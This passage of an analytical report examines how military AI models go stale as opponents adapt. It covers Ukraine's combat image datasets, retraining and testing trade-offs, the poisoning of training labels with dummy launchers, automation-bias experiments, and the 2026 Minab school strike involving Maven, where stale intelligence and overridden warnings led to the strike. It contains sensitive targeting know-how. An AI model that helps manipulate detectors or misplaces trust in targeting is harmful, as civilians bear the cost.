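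The Dataroom began with ordinary and thermal images that service members had recorded in action, showing aerial targets including Shahed-type drones. *Over 100 Ukrainian companies are already leveraging Brave1 Dataroom*, a later article by the ministry, says the images cover different weather, times of day and sensors. That variety should help with covariate shift, but it doesn't show how old the images are. The ministry promised at the launch to expand the collection gradually but gave no schedule, and even a large collection can lack images of a drone that first appeared last month.

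Adding new material is a more explicit part of Avengers Labs, a separate platform that the defence ministry also runs. *Ukraine to give Britain access to battlefield data to train AI* (Antoniuk, 2026) describes about 5 million images and video frames, including tanks, artillery, infantry and drones. Much of the material comes from the Delta system, and Ukraine continually adds to it. Up to 12 British defence companies will be able to train models on the platform (Mukhina, 2026, *Ukraine is opening access to 5 million frames of real combat*). In UNITED24 Media's *How Ukraine's Exclusive War Data Trains AI*, an official explained that developers can't copy the data because they submit their code and the platform does the training. This protects the images but may make it harder for outside developers to spot wrong labels.

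The only public evidence that the Dataroom speeds up updates is official claims. The ministry says real-world data significantly improve recognition accuracy and reduce response times, but it gives no figures for either, and "response times" may refer to how quickly an interceptor reacts rather than how quickly models are updated. To show that updates have become faster, the ministry would have to publish the dates when a new drone variant appeared, when its images entered the collection and when a retrained model reached the front. The higher interception rate in 2026 is encouraging, but better interceptors or more of them could also explain it.

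Still, the Dataroom plausibly saves time, since 100 companies no longer have to collect and label the same images separately. But if the shared collection contains a wrong label or lacks a new variant, many companies' models will make the same mistake.

Allies may benefit less than Ukraine does from algorithms tested in battle, which could already be going out of date when they arrive. Interfax-Ukraine's *Brave1 спільно з Palantir запускають платформу Dataroom* reports a plan to pass such algorithms on to them. Kazocins warned NATO countries against buying large numbers of Ukraine's best drones and storing them for a future war. He thinks they should buy a service that keeps developing, and this also seems sensible for recognition software.

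### What an army risks by updating faster

Testing is an obvious place to save time, because every extra week makes the model stale for longer. With P = 8, a week of testing that lengthens D from two weeks to three lowers average accuracy from 79% to 73%. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how many updates are faulty. Suppose a faulty update finds only 20% of launchers, and testers would catch it and keep the old model in use. Treating each eight-week period separately, the averages are:

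| Share of updates that are faulty | Without the test | With the test |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 74% | 70% |
| 3 in 10 | 63% | 65% |

The extra week of testing helps find more launchers only if faulty updates are common. But a faulty update may also classify farm lorries as launchers, which could lead to a strike on a farmer that a later update can't undo. The risk of false alarms is therefore a stronger reason to test than the risk of missing launchers. An army can shorten the test, for example by running the new model beside the old one on live footage and asking analysts to examine the vehicles on which the two disagree. This won't reveal mistakes that both models make.

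A hurried update can also make a neural network forget. If developers continue training a network only on launchers in sheds, the training changes many of the same parameters that the network used to recognise launchers in fields. The network may get better at sheds but worse at fields, and an opponent who discovers this can move launchers back into the open, much as the spammers in Dalvi and colleagues' game returned to their old tricks. Developers can reduce forgetting by keeping older images in the training data, and by testing each new version on a fixed set of old tactics and rejecting it if it scores much worse. But after concept drift, some old examples become misleading. Thousands of photographs labelled "farm shed, no launcher" were correct when analysts labelled them, but they now make the model less likely to flag a shed with a launcher inside. Developers therefore also need time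 to decide which old examples to keep.

Haste also makes it easier for an opponent to tamper with the training data, because hurried analysts are more likely to label dummy launchers as real. Waiting for better confirmation of each label reduces this risk but lengthens D.

Rapid retraining can reinforce a model's blind spots even without deception. In the hiding example, the detector finds 45 launchers and misses 55. If the army labels only the vehicles that raised an alert, the next version gets 45 more examples of launchers the old one could recognise and none of those it missed. The random checks of vehicles without alerts would supply useful training data as well as a warning that something had changed.

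### Looking up current documents

The owner of a language model can avoid part of this cycle by using retrieval, which connects the model to a collection of current documents instead of retraining it. The software divides the documents into passages, searches for those that best match the user's question and adds them to the text the model receives. A model with a knowledge cutoff in 2025 can then name a commander appointed this morning, if somebody has filed a report on the appointment. For facts of this kind, D falls from months to the time it takes to write and file the report.

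Retrieval doesn't change the model's parameters. If the model learned from older wars that a convoy of fuel lorries means an attack is coming, it may still interpret a new report that way even though the enemy now uses such convoys as decoys. The user could add a document explaining the new tactic, but only after someone has discovered it. The model may also fill gaps between the retrieved passages with what it learned in training, and the reader can't easily tell which statements came from which source.

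The search can also return outdated information. Suppose a report from March states that a brigade's headquarters is in a school, and a report from June mentions that "the staff moved to the mill". If a user asks where the brigade's headquarters is, a search that ranks passages by how closely they match the question may put the March report first because it uses the same words. Sorting by date would help here, but a new document can repeat old information, and its recent date then makes that information look more reliable than it is.

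Retrieval also doesn't correct stale records, such as maps that lack the school at Minab, or fix an image detector that feeds the language model. If the detector finds only 45 of 100 launchers, the collection will have no report of the other 55 unless another source reports them, and the language model may write an up-to-date summary that covers only the 45.

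## Automation bias and algorithm aversion in experiments

Until a stale model is updated, an army depends on the people who review its output. They may notice that something is wrong and check more carefully, or they may keep trusting the model as they did when it was accurate. Much of the evidence on how reviewers respond comes from aviation research, but several recent experiments have used military tasks.

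### Errors of omission and commission

*What is Human in Judgment* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) describes two kinds of error that automation bias can cause. People make errors of omission when they fail to act because the software raised no alert, and errors of commission when they act on a wrong recommendation.

An opponent who hides launchers and uses lookalikes can cause errors of both omission and commission. In the earlier example, the 55 launchers without an alert can lead to errors of omission, and the 180 false alerts to errors of commission. New equipment can also lead to errors of omission. The Australian Army Research Centre describes vision AI as labelling an object if it is in the system's digital library, so a vehicle missing from the library may get no label.

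In *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, Wickens, Clegg and colleagues also separate wrong advice from missing advice. They link wrong advice to automation bias and missing advice to complacency, which roughly means people have stopped checking. They studied both at the first failure after a long run of correct performance, which is also when a stale model would first mislead its users.

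Algorithm aversion leads to the opposite mistake, rejecting correct advice, as the crew of the USS Vincennes did before shooting down an airliner in 1988. Kahn and colleagues point out that someone free of automation bias isn't necessarily averse to algorithms, because a good reviewer accepts correct advice and rejects wrong advice. Experiments therefore have to record whether the machine was right as well as how often people followed it.

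### Why steady reliability lowers vigilance

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) reports the classic complacency experiment, which tested whether people watch a machine less closely when its performance never varies. Forty people used a flight simulator on a personal computer for four 30-minute sessions. They kept a target centred with a joystick and managed the fuel by hand, while software monitored the gauges for faults.

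*Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992), an earlier report on the experiment, covers 24 participants. Every ten-minute block contained 16 faults. In the constant condition, the software caught 14 faults in every block for half of the participants and 9 for the other half. In the variable condition, it alternated between 14 and 9. Participants had to catch the rest themselves, and the researchers had told them that the software was not completely reliable. On average, the software caught the same number of faults in both conditions.

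The two groups did not differ significantly in the first ten minutes, but the variable group was significantly better in all 11 later blocks. Its detection rate passed 80% after the fourth block, while the constant group's stayed low. The 1993 paper reports that the constant group was substantially worse after about 20 minutes.

Parasuraman and colleagues had predicted this result from the psychological idea of premature cognitive commitment. People form a view of a device when they first encounter it, and that view becomes fixed if the device always behaves the same way. Participants in the constant condition who had seven faults to catch in each block did not do significantly better than those who had only two, which counts against the simpler explanation that faults were too rare to hold people's attention. But with so few people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a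 moderate difference, so rarity may still matter. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera that also found, across studies, that people made more automation-bias errors with constantly accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied.

Reviewers have far longer than 20 minutes to get used to a detector that works well for eight weeks, so they may be at their least alert when the opponent starts hiding launchers. The last 20 minutes of the experiment suggest what could happen next. The researchers switched the software off, so participants had to catch every fault. The constant group improved but did not reach the variable group's level.

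Those participants had more help than an analyst with a stale model would have. They could see a fault by looking at the gauge. A red light had also come on whenever the software caught a fault, so when the light stopped coming on, they had a clue that the software had stopped working. An army's analysts might get a similar clue if the opponent only hid launchers, because alerts would fall from 135 to 90. If the opponent also used lookalikes, alerts would rise to 225 and the software would seem to be detecting more launchers than before.

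The variable group performed well, but its participants could see the software's failures on the gauges. A detector's accuracy would also vary if an adversary changed tactics frequently, falling with each new tactic and recovering with each update. If nobody tells analysts about launchers the detector missed, however, a detector that alternates between 90% and 45% may look steady to them, so the variation may not keep them alert.

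Participants detected faults very efficiently when monitoring the gauges was their only task, and it no longer mattered whether the software's reliability varied. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review by Parasuraman and Manzey, likewise reports that complacency occurs when manual tasks compete with the automated one for a person's attention. An analyst who only reviews alerts may therefore stay more vigilant than one who also answers the radio and briefs a commander.

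### Nine thousand adults identify aircraft

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) tested how people respond to advice on a simple military task. They surveyed about 1,000 adults in each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants judged whether an aircraft belonged to their own country or an enemy by checking a few features of its shape. After five practice rounds with feedback, they judged ten more aircraft, with seven or ten seconds for each and some features partly or completely hidden.

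After most of these judgements, participants received a recommendation from either a human analyst or an AI algorithm and could change their answer. The researchers described some advisers as having "undergone extensive testing and training" for the task and others as still undergoing both. In the control rounds, participants received no advice and their first answer stood.

Participants changed their answer in 23% of the rounds in which they could. When the adviser was an AI, the rate varied with their background in AI, measured by an index of knowledge, familiarity and experience. After adjustment for other factors, the rate was 20% for people with the least background, rose to 25% as background increased, and fell to 16% for people with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that beginners distrust AI somewhat, people with a little knowledge trust it too much, and people with a lot of knowledge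 rely on it about as much as they should. They compare this to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it.

These rates count changes to both right and wrong answers, so they can't show on their own who relied on AI too much. People with the most AI background changed their answers even less often than the beginners, whom the paper calls averse. A separate analysis gives the authors' interpretation some support. Among participants who had done badly during practice, accuracy in using the algorithm's advice rose from about 50% to nearly 70% as AI background increased.

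Participants also relied on the AI less when they had reason to trust themselves. Those who got no practice rounds right changed their answer over 25% of the time after AI advice, compared with 18% of the time for those who got all five right. The description of the adviser also mattered. People followed the human more often than the AI when both were described as well tested, but followed the AI more often when both were described as still in testing.

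The experiment mainly measures first impressions. The researchers randomized whether each recommendation was right, so on average even an adviser described as well tested was right only half the time. The adviser could also change between rounds, so participants had no chance to get used to it. They averaged 2.65 correct answers out of five during practice, barely better than guessing between two options, so many of them had little basis for rejecting bad advice.

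### West Point cadets and civilians

Kahn and colleagues repeated the aircraft experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 participants from the earlier survey who had attended university and were 25 or younger.

In the paper's main analysis, cadets changed their answer in 6.5% of rounds and civilians in 11.6%. The summary statistics put these figures at 14% and 23%, perhaps because the rounds were counted differently. Either way, cadets changed their answer about 40% less often than civilians.

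Kahn and colleagues tested whether people were following bad advice by looking only at AI advice in the easier rounds, where participants could check the aircraft for themselves.

| Outcome in easier rounds with AI advice | Cadets | Civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Followed wrong advice, share of all these rounds | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Followed wrong advice, predicted share when advice was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |
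| Rejected right advice, share of all these rounds | 44.4% | 45.1% |

The cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as the civilians, and this difference remained after adjustment for age, sex, practice scores, AI background and attitudes to AI. The two groups did not differ significantly in how often they rejected correct advice. If the second result is sound, the cadets were better at recognising bad advice and didn't just distrust all advice more.

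However, the figures for rejecting right advice are probably too high. Kahn and colleagues say they selected rounds in which the AI contradicted the participant's first answer, and they count 516 such rounds for the cadets. But the 236 cadets each had five easier rounds, with a four-in-nine chance of AI advice, so they would have had about 524 rounds with AI advice of any kind. The 516 therefore seem to include rounds in which the AI agreed with the cadet. If half of them had right advice, cadets "rejected" it in 229 of about 258 rounds, or nearly nine times in ten. In many of those rounds, the cadet had presumably already given the right answer, so had nothing to change. Kahn and colleagues caution that their measure can't separate distrust of the AI from confidence in one's first answer. The result on wrong advice is more convincing, because someone who switches from a right answer to a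 wrong one has clearly made a mistake.

Another weakness is that the civilians answered in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, when AI tools were much more widely used. Kahn and colleagues argue that the comparison is still valid because the aircraft task doesn't depend on knowledge of technology and most people's understanding of AI is still at an early stage. They accept that greater exposure explains some of the cadets' higher scores for AI background. Civilians surveyed in 2025 might have been more cautious too, after several years of seeing chatbots make mistakes.

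The groups differed in other ways. Cadets got 77% of practice rounds right, compared with 52% for civilians, and 72% of cadets were male, compared with 43% of civilians. The statistical adjustment should account for part of these differences. But the civilians came from nine countries, and 45% of the invited cadets chose to take part. The experiment can't show whether West Point's training caused the difference or whether the academy attracts people who are harder to sway.

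The cadets' reaction to the adviser's description may be the result most relevant to stale models. They changed their answer in 8.5% of rounds when the adviser was described as extensively tested, and in 4.6% when it was described as still in testing. The description made almost no difference to the civilians. Kahn and colleagues take the cadets' behaviour as a sign of well-calibrated trust. Their behaviour would be sensible if the description were informative, but in this experiment the advisers described as well tested were no more accurate than the others. A stale model may also have passed extensive tests, all carried out before the opponent changed tactics.

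The experiment did not test errors of omission. The cadets always received a recommendation before they could change an answer, so the results don't show whether they would spot an enemy aircraft that the software failed to report.

### Israeli personnel and a replica targeting system

*Black Box Warfare* (2026), published online in July in the Journal of Conflict Resolution, came closer to real targeting decisions. Yahli Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross recreated the interface and functions of a military's decision-support system for targeting and tested its effect on 2,015 Israeli military personnel in two experiments. The abstract, reproduced in Schneier's *AI for Military Support* (2026), reports strong evidence of algorithm aversion, especially when a strike was likely to cause high collateral damage.

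The University of Haifa project description *The Use of Military AI Tools vs. “Traditional” Decision-Making in Targeting Processes* outlines experiments in which participants would assess targets generated by either AI or human analysts. The researchers wanted to know whether people would defer more to the AI because it seemed objective, or less because they doubted its abilities and were unsure who would be accountable for mistakes.

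In *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, Shereshevsky (2026) reports that participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers. The gap disappeared when participants received more detailed information. He and his colleagues found no evidence of automation bias, though he stresses that this is a single study with clear limitations. He also criticises legal and ethical scholars for often assuming, without evidence, that people will approve whatever a targeting system recommends.

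The study is good evidence against the claim that soldiers automatically prefer a machine's advice to a person's. It is weaker evidence on whether they would catch a machine's mistakes. Suppose reviewers approve 80% of the mistaken strikes that analysts propose and 70% of those that software proposes. They trust the software less but still approve most of its mistaken strikes. To learn how well people catch a system's errors, researchers would have to compare how often people approve its right and wrong recommendations.

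It is also hard to say whether the participants were too cautious, because that depends on how accurate the system is. If the opponent has adapted and the software is now less reliable than a human analyst, people are right to trust the analyst more.

### Why the experiments disagree

The simulator experiment found complacency, the Israeli experiment found aversion, and the aircraft experiments found some of both. Much of the disagreement probably comes from differences in how long people worked with the software. Participants in the simulator used one system for up to two hours and became complacent after about 20 minutes. Those in the aircraft task had ten short rounds, and their adviser could change each round. A soldier might distrust a new system at first and hardly check it by the tenth week, but none of these experiments followed people for that long.

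The timing of advice may also matter. In the aircraft task, participants committed to an answer before they saw any advice, so they had their own judgement to defend. But Maven's users see a yellow box around an object the software has already identified. The aircraft experiments may therefore underestimate how strongly software sways people when its recommendation comes first.

Decisions about strikes also differ from a quiz about aircraft because refusing a strike leaves things as they are, while approving one may kill civilians. Kahn and colleagues cite research in which people judged harmful inaction less severely than harmful action with equivalent outcomes. This tendency would make a reviewer cautious about any doubtful strike, whether a person or software proposed it. It would explain the extra caution about software only if people feel more to blame for a mistake when they have relied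 on a machine. In air defence, waiting can also get people killed, so the Israeli results may not apply there.

Of these, only the flight simulator experiment changed the automation's reliability while people were using it. In the variable condition, the software alternated between two levels of reliability from the start, and in both conditions the researchers switched it off at the end. The study by Wickens and colleagues comes close because it examined the first failure after a period of good performance. In the aircraft task, the advice was equally unreliable throughout, and the Israeli study compared sources of information rather than changes over time.

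A stale model usually becomes less accurate after a long period of good performance, but its recommendations still look normal and many are still right. None of these experiments reproduces that situation. A better test would give reviewers a model that is right 95% of the time for several weeks, reduce its accuracy to 70% without telling them, and compare the share of errors they correct before and after. It should also delay the feedback, because armies often learn late, or never, whether a target was real.

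### How a loss of vigilance adds to a loss of accuracy

A simple example shows what is at stake. Let m be the share of recommendations the model gets right, c the share of its errors that the reviewer corrects, and f the share of its right answers that the reviewer wrongly overturns. The pair is then right this often:

share right = m(1 − f) + (1 − m)c

Suppose a model is right 95% of the time, and its reviewer corrects half its errors but overturns 1% of its right answers. Together they are right 96.6% of the time. The opponent then changes tactics, and the model's accuracy falls to 70%. If the reviewer still corrects half the errors, the combined accuracy is 84.3%. If the reviewer has come to trust the model after months of accurate results and now corrects only a fifth of its errors, the combined accuracy is 75.3%.

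In 1,000 decisions, the model alone would make 300 mistakes. The first reviewer reduces that to 157, and the second to 247. The second reviewer still helps, but most of the protection the army expected from human review is lost.

The table adds a distrustful reviewer, who corrects half the errors but also overturns 10% of the right answers.

| Reviewer | Errors corrected | Right answers overturned | Pair right when model is at 95% | Pair right when model is at 70% |
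|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vigilant | 50% | 1% | 96.6% | 84.3% |
| Trusting | 20% | 1% | 95.1% | 75.3% |
| Distrustful | 50% | 10% | 88.0% | 78.0% |

The distrustful reviewer and an accurate model together do worse than the model would alone, but with the stale model, the same reviewer improves the results and does better than the trusting reviewer. How much distrust is useful depends on the model's current accuracy, which the reviewer doesn't know.

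The vigilant and trusting reviewers are hard to tell apart while the model is accurate, because their results differ by only 1.5 percentage points. An army would need about 2,800 confirmed decisions from each reviewer to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The difference becomes obvious only after the opponent adapts, when it grows to nine points.

The example treats c and f as fixed for each reviewer, but a stale model may also make errors that are harder to recognise. A convincing dummy launcher can fool both the software and an attentive analyst, which lowers c. The example also leaves out launchers that raised no alert.

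### Which remedies improve judgement

A remedy may raise trust in general or only trust that the model deserves. In the example, a good remedy raises c or lowers f without worsening the other. A remedy that only makes people follow more advice lowers both. It will seem to work in a test with an accurate model but do harm when the model is stale. Turning the distrustful reviewer into the trusting one, for instance, would raise the pair's accuracy from 88.0% to 95.1% with the good model but lower it from 78.0% to 75.3% with the stale one.

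Some evidence suggests that training helps. The cadets followed less wrong advice than the civilians, apparently without rejecting more right advice, as we would expect if their trust were well placed. But nobody assigned people to West Point at random, and Kahn and colleagues say that their paper can't establish the cause. Horowitz and Kahn's results also suggest a risk in very short courses, because people with a little background in AI followed it more readily than people with almost none. This compares different people, so it doesn't prove that a one-day course would make soldiers too trusting, but an army could easily test soldiers before and after one.

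The content of training probably matters more than its length. A course on how a detector works may not prepare analysts for its failures. The simulator results suggest that reviewers should practise with software whose accuracy changes and be shown its failures afterwards. Instructors could run an old version of the army's own model on recent footage to produce realistic mistakes.

Confidence displays look less promising in the form the aircraft experiments tested. Cadets were more willing to change their answers when the adviser was described as extensively tested, even though its advice was no better. A numerical score for each target would be more detailed, but a stale model can assign a high score to a wrong answer, as in the Air Force test that Simpson described.

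Displaying recent results would be more useful, for example "27 of the last 40 checked alerts were right", with the date of the latest check. If people checked enough alerts, that figure would fall when the opponent introduced lookalikes. It would not count launchers the detector missed, so the display should also include results from random checks of vehicles without alerts.

The abstract of *Black Box Warfare* reports that features that explained the AI's recommendations reduced aversion among the Israeli personnel and led them to evaluate the recommendations more thoughtfully. This could help people trust the recommendations that deserve it, but the disappearance of the gap between AI and human sources doesn't show that it did. Participants may have become better at recognising good recommendations, or they may have become more willing to approve all of them.

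An explanation from a stale model can be as persuasive as one from a current model. For example, the explanation for flagging a lorry might be that it has a long tube, stands near a military road and arrived at night. All of that could be true of a farm lorry with a dummy tube. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti which suggests that explanations can increase misplaced trust if they are too simple or take too much mental effort, especially among people who know little about AI. Explanations are more useful when they give the analyst something to check, such as the original image and the date of each report, rather than only reasons to agree.

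Forced reflection makes reviewers think before they can accept a recommendation. For example, the software might hide its label for a target until analysts have recorded what they see, or require them to name one piece of evidence against that label. According to Romeo and Conti's review, the most effective designs encourage users to think critically and verify recommendations independently. Of the four remedies, forced reflection seems most likely to improve deserved trust, because the reviewer compares the recommendation with other evidence instead of judging how trustworthy the software seems.

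But independent checks take time. At the US Army's hoped-for rate of 1,000 decisions an hour, a cell of 20 people would have 72 seconds for each decision, even if each needed only one person. Under such pressure, analysts may start to write the same objection every time. Reflection also can't help much without independent evidence. Kahn and colleagues left the harder aircraft rounds out of their analysis of errors because one identifying feature was completely hidden, so participants couldn't verify the answer by looking.

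An older remedy is to return the task to people from time to time. *A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation* describes this as an experimentally well-understood way to prevent complacency. Analysts might search part of the day's footage without any yellow boxes and then compare their results with the software's. This would keep them in practice and could reveal launchers the detector had missed. In another experiment in the 1992 report, people alternated between manual and automated control every ten minutes, and Parasuraman and colleagues found no lasting loss of performance when manual control returned.

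An army should also measure its reviewers' vigilance directly, for instance by adding known errors to the recommendations they receive during exercises. About 40 such errors per reviewer would usually be enough to distinguish one who corrects half of them from one who corrects a fifth, whereas making the same distinction from ordinary decisions would take 2,800 of them. Some correct recommendations should have unusual features, so that reviewers can't score well by rejecting anything odd. The errors should also include ones caused by the opponent's latest tricks, because a reviewer who catches every inflatable launcher from last year may still approve a strike on a lorry with a new kind of dummy tube.

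## What human reviewers missed or overrode in four military cases

In an experiment, researchers know which recommendations are wrong because they planted the errors. After a real strike, investigators have to work out what was wrong from records and interviews, and they seldom try unless something has gone badly wrong. Armed forces also rarely publish how many mistaken strikes their reviewers stopped, so real cases can show how human review fails but not how often it does.

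### An old entry for a school at Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US war with Iran, American missiles hit Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern town of Minab. Two Tomahawk cruise missiles struck the building and its grounds, according to *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (Los Angeles Times, 2026), a Bloomberg investigation that draws on anonymous interviews with officials involved in the Pentagon's internal inquiry. *When Intelligence Fails*, a legal analysis published by Just Security, says three missiles hit the compound as a whole.

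Published death tolls range from 156 to nearly 200. *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms* (DeCamp, 2026) gives the Minab prosecutor's April count of 156, which includes 120 pupils and 26 teachers. Human Rights Watch (2026) cites Iranian authorities as reporting at least 175 deaths. Iranian state media reported 168 children and 14 adults killed, according to the CNN report *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* (Cohen). The highest total, nearly 200, comes from *U.S. analyst's missed remark surfaced in inquiry into deadly Iran school strike* (Los Angeles Times, 2026), an earlier Bloomberg report that put the number of children at about 120.

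The school stood on land that had once been part of a naval compound of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) says the two still formed a single site in satellite images from 2013. Images from 2016 show a fence between them and a separate entrance for the school. By 2018 the school had brightly painted walls, a football pitch and playground markings visible to satellites. It operated openly, and Reuters found it in Iranian business listings. The main US intelligence database still classified the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility.

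At least one American analyst noticed the change and in 2019 wrote remarks about the site in a digital intelligence tool. The tool was not linked to the database the military uses to develop targets, and nobody passed the remarks on to commanders. The analyst also told one other person, according to New York Times reporting that Bloomberg cites. Others reviewed the building several more times in the following years without updating the database. When the war began, targeting staff were using seven-year-old imagery.

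The database, MIDB, dates from the 1980s, and people often type in changes by hand. The US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, criticised its "long-standing deficiencies" in 2020. Its planned replacement is years behind schedule. Under a Pentagon targeting document revised in April 2026, MIDB is still the authoritative source for both target lists and no-strike lists, which name places that forces must not attack. A check against the no-strike list would probably not have helped at Minab, because if nobody had entered the school in the database, it would have been missing from that list too.

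Old target data were a familiar problem. Former officials told Bloomberg that some of the data for Syria in the mid-2010s were 10 or 20 years old, and that staff worked double shifts and weekends to update them by hand. A similar effort for North Korea began in 2017 and covered several thousand targets. Even with new satellite images, updating the critical information took more than a year.

Minab is a clear example of a stale record. The information needed to correct it had been in an American computer system for almost seven years. No published account shows that a model's training data were out of date, or that Iran had changed its behaviour to mislead American software.

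### How the entry passed through review

Central Command, the US headquarters for the Middle East, loaded the site into Maven with other potential targets, its classification still uncorrected. It became one of the recommended targets for the first day. According to *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026), the site was probably already on a list that the command had built up over decades, so the software didn't have to find it.

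Accounts differ on how much Claude, the language model inside Maven, contributed to the wider target list. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* states that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. The New York Times (2026) reported in March that Claude doesn't directly create targets but works with Maven and other software to identify points of interest. Neither account shows what, if anything, Claude did with the Minab entry.

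US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, or at least one every 86 seconds. Reviewers had longer than that for each target, because planning began before the first launch. The New Indian Express, summarising Bloomberg's investigation, reports that staff had to assess and approve more than 1,000 potential targets within days after diplomatic talks collapsed. Staff in earlier conflicts had spent hours preparing lists of proposed targets, and Maven cut much of that work to several minutes.

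Nobody has published how long reviewers spent on Minab. If ten teams worked around the clock for three days on 1,000 targets, each target would get 43 minutes of one team's attention. That is enough time to compare an old satellite image with a new one, but only if the team has a new one and thinks to look at it.

Several groups normally review a target, including intelligence analysts, imagery specialists, lawyers and commanders. Officials told Bloomberg that confidence in the site's military classification stayed high throughout, according to The New Indian Express. The previous group's approval may have reassured each group, although all of them relied on one old entry.

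Several further checks could have interrupted this, including target vetting, in which officials look at new imagery and any disagreements about what a target is. Commanders can choose whether to order vetting, but a former senior intelligence official told Bloomberg that skipping it for the opening day of a campaign would be "unthinkable". Central Command vetted targets before the war, but whether it used this formal process is unclear, according to The Decoder.

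Albergotti adds that human reviewers would usually recheck targets 24 to 48 hours before a strike. If something seemed odd, they could request a pixel-by-pixel comparison of old and new images using computer vision. Military experts told him they didn't know whether anyone had requested this for Minab. A reviewer who saw only the old image would have had little reason to request it.

The Pentagon also had teams that specialised in reducing harm to civilians, but Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had dismantled most of them. Central Command's team shrank from ten people to one and did not review the Minab site. Officials attributed the lack of review partly to the cuts and partly to a decision to leave the team out of planning. Bloomberg cautions that a review might not have caught the error. Still, the team normally mapped the civilian surroundings of a target, which seems more likely to reveal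 a school than rereading the database entry.

### Ignored warnings and mistaken expectations of Maven

In July 2026, CNN reported that senior commanders had bypassed warnings that intelligence about potential targets in Iran was severely out of date. According to The New Arab, the warnings were built into the platform staff use to develop targets and repeatedly prompted them to re-verify old intelligence. Two of CNN's sources said commanders ignored the warnings for "expediency", in a rush to supply targets at the start of the war, and that this decision contributed directly to the strike on the school.

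In Bloomberg's September investigation, officials said some Central Command personnel relied too much on the AI in Maven and expected it to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence. Bloomberg could not establish why they expected this.

If CNN's account is right, software raised an alert and people overrode it. Bloomberg describes people who saw no alert from Maven and took its absence as reassurance, which would be an error of omission. Both accounts can be true, because CNN's is about senior commanders and Bloomberg's is about "some personnel", who may have been looking at different screens. The warnings may even have encouraged the mistaken belief about Maven, because a planner who knows that one program warns about old intelligence might reasonably assume that the program at the centre of the operation does too.

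Neither report shows that a warning named the school. If the warnings covered much of the target list, commanders knew that some entries were probably wrong, but not which ones. In that case, they risked other people's lives by approving the whole list, but that is different from approving a strike on a building after being told it might be a school.

Palantir denies that Maven was to blame. A spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company is not responsible for the data in Maven or for finding weaknesses in the intelligence, and that there is no evidence of a fault in its software. Two people familiar with its Pentagon contracts agreed that the government is primarily responsible for data quality. They added that military users often develop their own understanding of what such tools do, which can differ from the contract.

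After the strike, Palantir added functions to Maven that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies that human reviewers may have missed. A person familiar with the work said these functions had already caught some anomalies. The additions suggest that the check was technically feasible, and that people who expected Maven to perform it were wrong about the product rather than about what software can do. They don't prove that the earlier version malfunctioned, since it may never have been meant to perform this check.

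### Human error and over-reliance on AI

Early reports blamed human error. Officials interviewed by The New York Times in March thought the cause was probably a common human error rather than new technology. The Washington Post (2026) likewise reported a probable intelligence error on the target list. Albergotti argues that AI would have been unlikely to make this mistake because it can take in far more satellite imagery and public information than human analysts.

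The history of the entry supports part of this, because people left the classification unchanged for years before anyone at Central Command was in a hurry to start a war. However, Albergotti's article appeared on 18 March, months before the reports about ignored warnings and expectations of Maven, and much of it describes how former officials say targeting usually works. The fact that software could have found the school is also little evidence that the software in use was being used to look for it.

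The officials who later spoke to Bloomberg listed over-reliance on AI as one of several causes, along with outdated intelligence, compressed planning and the loss of civilian-protection staff. Their account is stronger evidence than the early reports because they had direct knowledge of the inquiry. But they spoke anonymously about an unpublished document, and officials in an organisation under investigation may have reasons to emphasise one cause over another.

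Much of the disagreement is about whether slower planning would have saved the school. Several unhurried reviews after 2019 had failed to correct the entry, so extra days alone might have changed nothing. But those reviews weren't final checks before a strike, and a hurried planner is likely to skip a final check against a current image. Most plausibly, people created the error and left it uncorrected, and the pace of the operation and misplaced trust in Maven removed some of the last chances to find it.

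The Pentagon's report might settle some of this. An Air Force general from outside Central Command led the inquiry and submitted his findings in April. In mid-October, *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* (The Straits Times) reported that Hegseth's advisers intended to withhold the report until at least after the 3 November elections. The Pentagon had apparently not released it by early December. The United States has not publicly accepted responsibility, while United Nations investigators concluded that it had failed to do everything feasible to verify the target.

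Cohen reports that Central Command also let only a handful of its officers see the interviews with service members involved in the strike, although they could have helped commanders who were still choosing targets in Iran. By early July, the Pentagon had not ordered the third stage of its usual damage assessment, in which analysts review all the relevant imagery and intelligence. A US official said the internal inquiry had replaced that stage and that the two could not run at the same time, but Cohen's sources disagreed. Either way, many reviewers were probably still approving targets four months after the strike without knowing in detail how their colleagues had overlooked a school.

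### Patriot crews and friendly aircraft in Iraq, 2003

The US Army's Patriot system detects aircraft and missiles by radar, classifies them and guides missiles to intercept them. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) examines three friendly-fire incidents involving the system during the 2003 invasion of Iraq as a case of automation bias. In two, Patriot units misclassified coalition aircraft and shot them down, killing three people. In the third, coalition forces mistook a Patriot battery for an enemy one.

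The first aircraft was a British Tornado returning from a mission. According to the British Ministry of Defence's 2004 inquiry, the Patriot system classified it as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar. The Patriot crew believed the missile was heading for them and had about a minute to decide whether to fire. Their training had focused on generic threats, with too little on threats specific to Iraq or on recognising false alarms. The Tornado's transponder, which should have answered an electronic query by identifying the plane as friendly, had probably failed.

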